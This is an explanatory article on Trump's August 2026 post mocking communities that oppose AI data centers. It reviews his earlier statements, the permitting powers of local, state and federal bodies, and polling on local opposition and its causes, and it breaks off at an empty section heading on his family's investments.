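# Trump's post calling communities that oppose AI data centers "backwards and poor"

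## What did Trump write, and what led up to it?

On Monday, August 31, 2026, President Donald Trump posted a short message on Truth Social, his social network, about American communities that were trying to keep out data centers. A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling they need, that runs artificial intelligence (AI) and other online services. Trump wrote that the only reason to refuse one was a wish to end up "backwards and poor", and that communities that would rather be "successful and rich" should "let Data Reign". The midterm elections were nine weeks away, and Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that Republicans had been scrambling to get out of the fight over data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026) describes Trump as the exception, while everyone else in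 both parties was attacking rivals for their past support of data centers.

### The text and its claims

Trump's post is six sentences long, and Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers* quotes it in full. He ended it with his name, which Gizmodo takes as a sign that he typed it himself rather than leaving it to his assistant, Natalie Harp.

Most of his claims can be checked. He promised communities that accept data centers "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", but did not say which taxes would fall or by how much, or distinguish temporary construction jobs from permanent ones. He wrote that there are "plenty of other places that want them", implying that a town that refuses a project would only send the money elsewhere. He also wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", suggesting that China benefits from the opposition. He did not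 allege, as some data center builders had, that China was behind it.

The claims conflict slightly. If plenty of other places want the projects, then a refusal in one county does little harm to the United States and gives China little reason to be happy. Trump's warning, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame", makes sense only if refusals become so common that developers run short of American sites, or if the delay itself does significant harm.

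The boldest words in the post, "the only reason", are also the easiest to refute if taken literally, since people can want their town to be rich and still object to a particular building next door. Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, that opponents feared higher electricity bills, drained wells, air and noise pollution, and a change in the character of the place, none of which Trump's post mentions.

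### What a data center is, and why AI needs so many

An AI model answers each request by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialized chips that work in parallel. Training a new model can occupy many thousands of those chips for weeks or months. Companies therefore pack the chips together in large buildings. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so each building also needs cooling, which often requires water. ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) lists the effects on neighbors: heavy use of land, water and energy, possible strain on the local grid, and few long-term jobs for the size of the place.

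The biggest of these buildings, called hyperscale data centers, usually serve a company such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Bedayn and colleagues noted that some dwarf football stadiums and use more energy than small cities.

More users and larger models both require more computation, so the industry keeps building data centers. US data center lease commitments passed $850 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a record, according to The Next Web's *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (2026). The demand for power is large too, though Trump often overstates it. In *Data centers need a lot of energy*, a PolitiFact fact-check published on July 14, Jacobson (2026) found the president's estimate far too high. The projections Jacobson gathered, for various years between 2028 and 2050, put data centers at 9% to 25% of total US electricity demand. Nine days later,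 Trump still said the industry needed "more than double" the electricity the country produces for every business, according to a transcript posted by Senate Democrats (2026).

### Who decides whether one goes up

A developer needs several separate permissions, and many of them come from people close to the site. Cities and counties generally control zoning, the rules on what a landowner may build where. A council or county board can refuse to rezone farmland, or it can declare a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building new data centers. Some counties and municipalities had done that by July, while most proposals for statewide halts were dying in legislatures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *President Trump Rips New York Data Center Ban* (2026). Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 alone, by The Next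 Web's account, and no governor had to lift a finger. (Local control is uneven, though. Texas counties have almost no power to zone, and The Texas Tribune has reported that most of the state's planned data centers are set for rural, unincorporated land.)

States issue environmental permits and write the tax rules. Many exempt data centers' purchases of servers and other equipment from sales tax, and state law usually governs the abatements that localities offer, which reduce property tax for a set number of years. A governor or legislature can also pause construction, as New York's governor did in July.

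A data center also needs a utility to connect it to the grid, or else it needs its own power plant. State regulators generally oversee both the connection and the price. In some places, very large customers now face large-load tariffs, which are special electricity terms meant to make them pay the costs they cause. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told state agencies to audit the projects seeking a grid connection, asking about their power, water, cooling, tax breaks and owners. He said any project that failed the audit should not be connected.

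The federal government plays a smaller role, mostly by helping developers. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits. The order also told the Commerce Secretary to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects, including data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In July 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance exempting power plants off the public grid from the federal acid-rain program, which the agency expected would make it easier to generate power just for data centers, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"*.

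None of this lets a president overrule a zoning board. As The Next Web pointed out, Trump's own executive order against state regulation of AI left data center zoning to the states. He had no way to lift New York's halt, and Congress had not given him one. When a provision to override state AI laws reached the Senate, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump could still argue his case, and he did so often over the summer of 2026.

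### What Trump had said before

Early in the year, Trump argued for data centers but acknowledged public concern about them. By March, CoStar had reported him saying that "many Americans are also concerned" about what AI would do to their electric bills, and that technology companies had an "obligation to provide for their own power needs". He then got large technology companies to sign a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge (ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility's charges). The companies were to build, bring or buy the power they used and pay for the related infrastructure.

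On June 4, the House Energy and Commerce Committee warned that China was behind a campaign against AI data centers in the United States. When reporters raised this with Trump the same day at a White House event on coal, he rejected the idea, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). "They do things to us, and we do things to them," he said. His August 31 line about a delighted China brought the country back into the argument over local opposition. It does not strictly contradict his earlier answer, because a government can welcome a movement it did nothing to create.

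New York was his first big target. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused construction for up to a year on new data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more (very roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes) while state officials worked out environmental standards. Izaguirre (2026), writing for the Associated Press, called it the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers. Trump replied on Truth Social the next day, in a much longer post than his August 31 one. Newsquawk's *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately* has the full text. He wrote that Hochul had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in the state, which overstated a temporary pause on the largest ones. He called data centers "Money Machines" and "Cash Cows", and said the taxes and jobs they bring "amount to LIQUID GOLD". He also said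 the projects would now go to Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and other states, and that America risked losing the technology to China.

Trump had already made nearly every promise and threat of the August 31 post in July, but with two differences. In July he blamed a named politician, who he said had acted "for political reasons", and her party, the "Radical Left Dumocrats". He said the people of New York would lose out, and called other communities "lucky" to get what New York would miss. He also wrote that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power", with anything left over going back to the state and the local community. He made the same point on July 23, in the remarks posted by Senate Democrats, insisting that data centers "pay their own way" and predicting that their surplus electricity would bring rates down.

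Trump had listed Texas among the states eager to take data centers, but on August 3, less than three weeks after his post about New York, Governor Abbott announced his audit and paused approvals until it was done. NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards and Poor’* puts the number of proposed data centers affected at about 1,800. Abbott, a Republican, had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" the previous November, but he was now doing something close to what Hochul had done.

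Trump's tone toward Texas was far milder. In an interview with Punchbowl News, a political news outlet, released on August 7, he said that the state "sort of is against data centers". He called this "a mistake" because other communities wanted the projects and would get the money, but he also said "I'm not taking positions". He said the industry "could be bigger than oil" for Texas, but gave no figure to support the comparison. He was more definite about the national stakes, saying "Whoever wins AI just wins," according to The Next Web's *‘Data centres could be bigger than oil’*.

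In that interview, Trump said, "If I were governor, I would want data centers so badly," and then, "I'll cut taxes." Benzinga's *Trump Says Data Centers Could Be Bigger Than Oil* (2026) interpreted this as advice to states to attract data centers with tax cuts. On that reading, states would cut taxes to draw developers in, whereas the August 31 post presented lower taxes as something communities would get in return for accepting them.

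The subject came up next at a White House meeting on August 19 with finance and cryptocurrency executives. A questioner said that many working-class Americans who loved the president were still cautious about AI, and asked what he would say to them. Trump talked about medical discoveries and construction work, then described what he would do as a mayor or governor with a chance to land a data center. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Speaks to Technology Leaders at the White House* (2026), he would "absolutely want it" because the jobs and the taxes paid were "enormous". He said officials who turned one down were "going to be left behind" because "there are plenty of places that want it", a phrase he repeated almost word for word twelve days later. He also acknowledged that the industry might need "a little public relations help", treating the opposition as a result of poor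 publicity.

The following morning he recorded an interview with Michael Cohen, his former lawyer and fixer, for Cohen's radio show. Part of it went online that evening and the full interview aired on Sunday, August 23, according to the opening note of Roll Call's *Michael Cohen Interviews Donald Trump for His Radio Show* (2026). This time Trump spoke about the communities themselves. "Communities that don't take a data center, they're making a mistake," he said in the passage Axios quoted, because of the "tremendous amounts of jobs and money". He also said that data centers were not taking power from the grid because their owners were building their own plants. Axios corrected him, reporting that some owners are doing so but other data centers will draw on the grid like any other customer.

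### What the August 31 post added

The economic argument and the warning about China were both old by the end of August. Trump added blame for the people living in these communities. Saying that a community is "making a mistake" suggests it has misjudged its own interest and might still be persuaded, whereas saying that it refuses because it wants to be "backwards and poor" faults its motives. The golden-goose sentence also assigns blame, using "we" for those who kill the goose but "you" for those at fault.

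Trump had earlier targeted Hochul, but he named no governor or party in this post. The charge had become harder to make along party lines after Abbott ordered a pause of his own. Trump also left out his July condition that data centers pay for their own water and power, although fear of higher bills and dry wells was a large part of the opponents' complaints.

Within hours of the post that Monday, reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about it. He told them that the president had called data centers an important part of the AI economy, but that the people who build them "have to build the power plants along with the data centers". Trump had stated that condition several times in the preceding months, but he did not include it that morning.

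## How many Americans opposed data centers, and why?

When Trump wrote his post, most polls found that 60% to 75% of Americans would oppose a data center in their area. The poll closest in time, one of YouGov's regular surveys for The Economist, finished on August 31, the day of the post. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) also reports that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good. A few polls in 2026 found much weaker opposition, partly because they asked a different question.

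### How quickly opinion changed

The best evidence of how opinion changed comes from Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news outlet Heatmap, which asked the same question four times in twelve months. In August 2025, respondents were evenly split, with about 43% supporting a data center near where they lived and 42% opposing it. Opposition reached 51% by February 2026 and 75% in the poll of August 8 to 13, with more than 60% strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). That last poll surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message and had a margin of error of 2.3 points, far too small to account for a change of more than 30 points.

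Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey of March 2 to 18. It found that 71% of respondents opposed building data centers for artificial intelligence in their local area, and barely a quarter were in favor. Strong opponents made up 48% of all respondents. Gallup modeled the wording on its long-running question about nuclear power plants, so the two results can be compared. Fewer people in the same survey, 53%, opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that opposition has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

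Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The first survey was conducted in February and March, and the second polled 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19. This was the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

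The Pew Research Center asked about the effects of data centers in surveys of 8,512 adults in January and 10,548 between July 20 and August 9. Over those months, the share calling data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. The share calling them mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose most, from 30% to 49%. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) also reports that a majority would be uncomfortable if a new data center started operating in their area.

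Americans were more positive about the benefits Trump promised, jobs and tax revenue, though opinion on these also worsened. In January, more people thought data centers were good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%), and the same was true of local tax revenue (23% to 12%), according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). By August, the "mostly bad" shares had risen to 24% for jobs and 21% for tax revenue. Even so, many people who would not want a data center nearby do not say it would hurt jobs or tax revenue.

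Polls taken after the post found no drop in opposition. In an October CNBC poll, 63% did not want an AI data center within 10 miles of home and 13% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that half of Americans opposed one within three miles that month, the highest figure since POLITICO began tracking the question in January, when it was 28%. It also found that backing data center construction now reduced a candidate's support, whereas ten months earlier it had slightly increased it. Late in November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found slightly lower opposition among voters than CNBC's poll had. None of these polls can show whether the post changed anyone's mind, since opposition had been rising for months before it.

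### Party, age and region

Democrats were the most opposed, but most Republicans and independents were opposed too. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed a local data center. Gallup also found majorities opposed in every party group, but the groups differed more in strong opposition: 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed.

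In CNBC's October poll, 29% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement said they would support a data center within 10 miles of home, and 40% said they would oppose one. Among all Republicans and Republican-leaning voters, support was 24%. The MAGA group was more supportive of AI development than of nearby data centers. About 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% favored a pause.

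The partisan gap grew during the year. Between January and July, opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 33% to 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). "It's rare to see political attitudes change this fast," said Seb Wride, head of polling at Public First, which ran the survey. Trump's advocacy may have widened the gap. E&E News reported that in an early 2026 round of the same poll, views of data centers moved noticeably when the question linked them to him. But this effect of question wording doesn't show how much of the real change came from him.

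The evidence on age is mixed. Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30 (70%) and the least among those 65 and older (57%), and young people in Pew's January survey were also more negative. Gallup found no meaningful difference by age, race, education, income, or whether people lived in cities or the country, but it found that women were more likely than men to be strongly opposed (55% versus 43%).

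Gallup found opposition of 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Much of the planned building is in the South. Virginia, Texas and Georgia have the most data centers planned, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). But Pew has found that living near an existing or planned site makes little difference to people's views. Even in the West, where opposition was lowest, a poll found that two-thirds of Oregon voters wanted a temporary block on new AI data centers and nearly 75% opposed the tax breaks that are common in the state, as VanderHart (2026) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting in August.

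### Why some polls found much milder views

The poll most favorable to the industry came from Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs. It surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and 20 and found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. The POLITICO Poll also found more support than opposition in January, when 37% favored a site within three miles and 28% opposed one. Opposition in that poll was still only 41% in July, compared with the 61% Annenberg found at about the same time.

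One cause of the difference is whether a poll offers a neutral answer. Almost none of Gallup's respondents took no side, whereas a quarter of Annenberg's respondents in the summer said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center. People with no firm view will often pick a side if given only two choices, but will choose neither if they can. For a fairer comparison, the last column of the table leaves out everyone who took no side and shows what share of the rest were opposed.

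| Poll | When (2026) | Site | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO Poll (Washington Examiner) | January | Within 3 miles | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | In their area | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | Local area | 71% | About 25% | About 74% |
| Milltown Partners (Axios) | May | Near home | 34% | 38% | 47% |
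| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | In their area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| POLITICO Poll (Washington Examiner) | July | Within 3 miles | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| CNBC (Political Wire) | October | Within 10 miles | 63% | 13% | 83% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled at nearly the same time in early spring, but their figures for opposition differed by 22 points. Among people who took a side, the gap was only about four points, so the neutral answer explains nearly all of the difference. For the same reason, Annenberg's 61% opposition in the summer was a worse result for the industry than Gallup's 71% in March.

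Milltown's figure for local opposition is far below every other result in the table except POLITICO's from January. Timing does not explain the gap. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reported that by mid-June, The Economist and YouGov had found 60% opposed to a data center in their community and 24% in favor. Milltown oversampled five states with current projects (Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina), but that seems unlikely to have produced extra support, given the high opposition Gallup found in the South and Midwest. Milltown's local result looks like an outlier. Even so, 49% of the same respondents supported a moratorium on building new data centers and only 16% opposed one.

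When one pollster asks the same people about several distances, support for data centers falls as the site gets closer. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that fewer than four in ten of 2,702 registered voters supported building data centers nationally in April, and that support was lower still for building them in their own community or near their homes. This pattern does not always hold across different polls. In October, CNBC's 10-mile question drew more opposition than POLITICO's three-mile question, the opposite of what distance alone would predict. It seems that few people picture an exact radius, and that other differences between the two polls mattered more.

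Support also depended on what the data centers were said to be for. In August the polling firm Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, surveyed 2,007 adults. A majority supported building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support dropped when the purpose was to train AI models, ITIF (2026) reports. Pollsters also described data centers differently. Gallup asked about data centers for AI. The Economist/YouGov question about the national interest defined them as "large facilities housing computer servers for storing and transmitting data", as quoted in The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026), which makes them sound ordinary. In June Rasmussen asked likely voters about "massive data centers needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems", according to Rasmussen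 Reports' *Questions* (2026). That wording might lower support by calling the data centers "massive" and recover some of it by calling them "needed".

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people before the midterms, 33% agreed that rapid construction of data centers was mostly good and 64% disagreed, Volcovici and Lange reported. The 64% could include people who would accept data centers at a slower pace. In early June, The Center Square, a news service, asked 2,585 registered voters to choose between local caution and encouragement. Voters chose caution by 62% to 24%, even though the question gave jobs, tax revenue and the digital economy as reasons for encouragement, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026).

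Surveys by groups with their own policy goals suggest that some opposition depends on the terms of a project. Global Strategy Group's *Climate Power GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), written for a climate campaign, reports that voters were far more receptive to data centers powered by wind and solar. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested arguments in favor of data centers. The argument that their taxes lower property taxes for people nearby, which is close to Trump's promise in the post, had net support of 36%. The top argument, that new data centers bring their own power and recycle water, had 37%. These results don't show that the arguments would still persuade people at a public meeting, where somebody would dispute them.

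### The reasons people gave

Gallup followed up its March survey in April by asking people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five gave reasons related to life in the area, such as more traffic, a growing population or better uses for the land. A similar share expected economic harm, including 15% who named higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News.

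Those last answers are the most relevant to Trump's charge that communities refuse data centers because they want to be "backwards and poor". A fair number of opponents feared that a data center would make them poorer, through higher bills, a higher cost of living or public money spent on the project. Like Trump, two-thirds of supporters gave economic reasons, with 55% naming jobs but only 13% mentioning tax revenue.

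Local opponents often complain about how the costs and benefits are divided. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that opponents, who already expect harm from the projects, also resent the tax breaks states offer to compete for them. Others object to how the data centers will be used. At a rally in Philadelphia on August 13, the protester Sharmin Hossain said that data centers help technology companies expand surveillance, and also cited climate change, water use and electricity costs (WHYY, *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026).

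Electricity bills may not be the strongest motive for opposing data centers, though they get much of the attention from politicians. Half of Americans told Pew in the summer that they thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the price and supply of energy opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who did not. Worry about the environment made a far larger difference, 78% against 52%. A Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 also found that expected quality of life mattered more to people's judgment than electricity prices, according to Harvard's Salata Institute. The survey compared data centers with car factories, warehouses and petrochemical plants. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed it, said people judged all of them "as a mix of benefits and burdens".

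Axios presented data centers as a stand-in for anger at AI in general, and noted that only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most Americans don't live near a data center, and someone can object to a proposed one without having an existing one nearby. ITIF's results are better evidence, because the same kind of building was less popular when it was used to train AI.

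Dislike of AI may well explain part of the opposition, but it can't easily explain why opposition grew so fast between Annenberg's two surveys. From spring to summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of respondents expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, which is not a statistically significant change. Regular users of AI were more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, nearly the same as the 64% of nonusers.

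Trump had suggested on August 19 that the industry needed "a little public relations help". There was some room for persuasion, since a quarter of Americans told Pew in January that they had heard nothing at all about data centers, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few people claimed to know a lot. But people who had heard more were more negative. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Perhaps people who already disliked data centers read more about them, or perhaps the news they read was mostly bad. Either way, just making more people aware of data centers doesn't look like a promising way to win them over.

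### How opposition became action

The first-quarter count of 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained by Miquel Vila, an analyst at the research firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts them as "blocked or delayed", a much looser category than cancelled, which is how some accounts treat all 75.

Cancellations were rarer but also rising. Vila's figures show six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). If those cancellations are among the same 75 projects, around fifty projects were delayed and might still go ahead. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later.

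Pew counted at least 1,500 data centers in development in February, so the 75 that opponents disrupted in one quarter were roughly 5% of the total, assuming the two counts define a project in similar ways. That is a lot for three months, but far from killing Trump's "Golden Goose". Computing capacity also kept growing. In Hoplamazian's *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*, Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI said that construction "hasn't slowed down", while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that community opposition had slowed approvals. Both can be right, because the data centers now opening were approved some time ago. Hoplamazian puts the chance that a project facing local opposition gets cancelled at roughly 50%.

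The number of active opposition groups also rose, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, with groups working in 49 states, according to Data Center Watch (2026). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in 14 states altogether, and Maine fell one House vote short of passing the first.

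Governors then imposed the large statewide pauses, in New York in July and in Texas in August. Governor Hochul's order exempts smaller data centers and ends within a year, while the length of Governor Abbott's pause depends on how quickly the state finishes its audit. By the end of August, Pennsylvania also had a new order on local approval of data centers.

In Boulder City, Nevada, the federal government set off the opposition by approving a data center on public land inside the city's boundaries. The Bureau of Land Management gave its approval over the summer without asking residents or carrying out an environmental assessment specific to the project. Because the land is federal, the city could not block the data center by refusing to rezone, yet it will have to provide emergency services and some utilities. The City Council voted unanimously to appeal. Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada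 Democrat, said that residents didn't like data centers and "certainly don't like having the choice taken away from them." She asked the state's governor to halt tax abatements for data centers on federal land until lawmakers could review them.

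## Why did Trump defend data centers when he knew they were unpopular?

Trump began supporting data centers before most Americans turned against them, and he has consistently argued that they bring money and jobs and that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI. These reasons explain his position better than the alternatives, because he was already acting on them in 2025, when polls were still even. Some commentators thought he had lost touch with voters and listened mostly to technology executives, and a consumer group accused him of enriching his family. His family does have investments, but nobody has shown that they influenced the post.

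### What he knew about the polls

In early September, POLITICO reported that Trump "knows the polling on data centers is bad", as quoted in The Week's *Why is Trump defending data centers?*. The source appears to be an unnamed senior White House official who spoke to POLITICO's Playbook newsletter. The official said the polling "isn't necessarily great" and that it was "incumbent upon us to explain our position", according to Raw Story's *Panicking Trump pushes political poison in last-ditch effort to save himself* (2026).

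The official's statement is decent evidence that Trump knew opinion was against him. It doesn't show which polls he had seen, whether he believed them, or how large he thought the opposition was. The official also had a reason to say it, since defending an unpopular policy on principle looks better than not knowing it is unpopular.

Trump's own words are better evidence that he knew data centers were unpopular. In the post he referred to an "anti Data Center movement", and twelve days earlier he had said the industry might need help with public relations. Raw Story reports that he has also said he won't punish Republicans who break with him over data centers, which suggests he doesn't think his position is winning votes.

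Other unnamed sources said Trump was firmly committed to data centers. One told The Washington Post that "Trump just personally cares about this topic" and that nobody could change his mind, as quoted by Reason (2026). A former administration official told POLITICO that Trump was "married to data centers no matter what" because nothing else was really creating jobs.

### What his administration had already done

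Trump signed his permitting order in July 2025, when Americans were still evenly split on data centers, so he was not defying public opinion when he committed himself to supporting them.

That July he also signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law that nearly every Republican in Congress voted for. Democrats have been reminding voters that it supports data center construction with "generous tax credits", according to a report in The Hill that The Week quotes. For servers and similar equipment, though, the main benefit is a faster deduction. A company that buys $1 billion of servers can deduct the whole amount in the first year instead of over several years. At the 21% corporate rate, this cuts a profitable company's tax bill by $210 million that year, but leaves nothing to deduct for those servers later.

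More federal help followed. *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures*, an article by Stockton and Slade for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, lists permission for data centers to build their own gas-fired power plants, relief from clean-air and clean-water rules, and an exemption from tariffs that other industries pay. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

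Trump also directed the government to study ways of using federal land for data centers, according to RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*. A federal report then identified 91.3 million acres of public land, nearly the size of Montana, as possible sites. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the effort to open that land, has tens of millions of dollars invested in the AI industry.

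Dropping data centers in August 2026 would have meant abandoning a program more than a year old. That makes Trump's persistence easier to understand, but other politicians with similar records did change course. *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, was the industry's biggest booster in the state in 2025 but had signed an order ending its fast-track permits by August 2026.

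### Economic growth

POLITICO wrote that Trump defended data centers because he saw them as one of the "few investment engines humming in an otherwise sputtering economy". He had long promised that factories would return to the United States, but data centers were the clearest sign of construction he could point to.

The figures support Trump on the size of the boom. Gioino cites Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached about 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% a year earlier. It had become the largest driver of growth in private investment. Gioino also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which attributed 39% of GDP growth through the third quarter of 2025 to information-processing equipment, a bigger share than during the dot-com boom. That category includes ordinary office computers as well as data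 center equipment.

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Economists usually calculate it by adding consumer spending, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. A data center and the servers inside it count as investment because their owner will use them for years.

Subtracting imports makes a large difference for data centers. In a made-up example, a company spends $10 billion on one, with $6 billion going to chips and servers from abroad and $4 billion to American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. The subtraction removes foreign production counted in the investment figure; the imports themselves don't shrink the economy. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used for AI.

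Epoch AI's figures imply that AI investment grew by about 0.7% of GDP in a year. If half of the extra money went to imported equipment, the direct boost to GDP would be about 0.35%. That is still a lot for one industry, but any estimate that counts the investment and ignores the imports overstates how much the economy depends on data centers.

Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. A company that spends $10 billion this year and the same amount next year adds nothing to growth in the second year. This is how data centers could contribute more to growth than consumer spending, as Gioino says they did, even though consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP. The boost also disappears if construction merely levels off, so a president who wants strong growth figures has reason to worry about local refusals long before they stop most projects.

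Trump has made the growth argument himself. In another post, quoted in CREW's *As Trump promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock*, he wrote that AI and data centers would be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". (CREW is Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group.)

Growth doesn't explain why he insulted the people whose consent he needed instead of offering them something. Industry insiders complained that he had no "well thought-out plan at the national level", such as a way to share profits, according to Raw Story. A panelist in a TV discussion carried by the Illinois public broadcaster WILL doubted that people expect to share in the wealth from a data center in their community. National growth figures are unlikely to convince them that they will.

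### China and pro-growth populism

Matthew Continetti, a conservative columnist, argued in The Wall Street Journal that Trump had not lost his populist touch. He wrote that Trump's populism had "always had a pro-growth streak" and that the president saw economic development as the key to winning the "strategic competition" with China. According to The Week's summary, Continetti sees AI as a field where the United States has a "qualitative edge" over its rivals.

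Trump talks about AI in much the same way. On September 13, at his golf club in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and "frankly I want to keep it that way". *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers* (Johnson, 2026) takes the quotation from a Washington Post report on Trump's refusal to slow AI development. He had been making this argument to different audiences since at least July, so he didn't invent it for the post. But in August he told Michael Cohen that the United States was leading "by a lot", and a bigger lead makes any one town's refusal matter less.

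Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told POLITICO that the anger over data centers was about "Broligarchs", his word for technology billionaires, and went "far deeper than electrical bills". If he is right, one would expect a populist president to side with the opponents.

Continetti wanted Republicans to keep supporting growth while dealing with "reasonable" concerns about data centers, but Trump's post acknowledged no such concerns. Continetti's account therefore explains Trump's policy better than it explains his message.

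### Who he was listening to

David A. Graham of The Atlantic thought Trump had misread the public. Graham pointed to the technology figures around the president, including Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI. Trump was also giving fewer speeches and holding fewer rallies, where he could have gauged how voters felt. As a result, Graham wrote, he was "not hearing from voters" who might have warned him.

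Graham seems to have written this before the post, because Raw Story's *Trump put himself in an 'unusual position' after he overlooked 'groundswell'* (2026) summarized an analysis in nearly the same words about a week earlier. If POLITICO's sources are right, Trump knew about the polls when he was interviewed about data centers, posted about them and had his staff defend the position. Graham could still be partly right, since a politician can know that a policy polls badly without grasping how strongly people feel, which is easier to see in a crowd than in a percentage. But the questioner at the August 19 meeting had given Trump that kind of warning in person.

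People close to Trump shared his view that the industry had a publicity problem. The White House official spoke of explaining the position, and Donald Trump Jr. made a similar argument after the midterms. At an Axios event on November 17, he said that "a lot of" the pushback "is manufactured", though he added that it was still real. Lotz (2026) reported in *Donald Trump Jr. signals investors underestimated AI pushback* that Trump Jr. blamed the founders of the big AI companies for being poor messengers.

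Some investors also expected the backlash to pass. Jason Calacanis, a Silicon Valley investor, predicted that politicians would go back to supporting data centers right after the midterms. Anyone who believes that has little reason to make concessions before then.

### The family's investments

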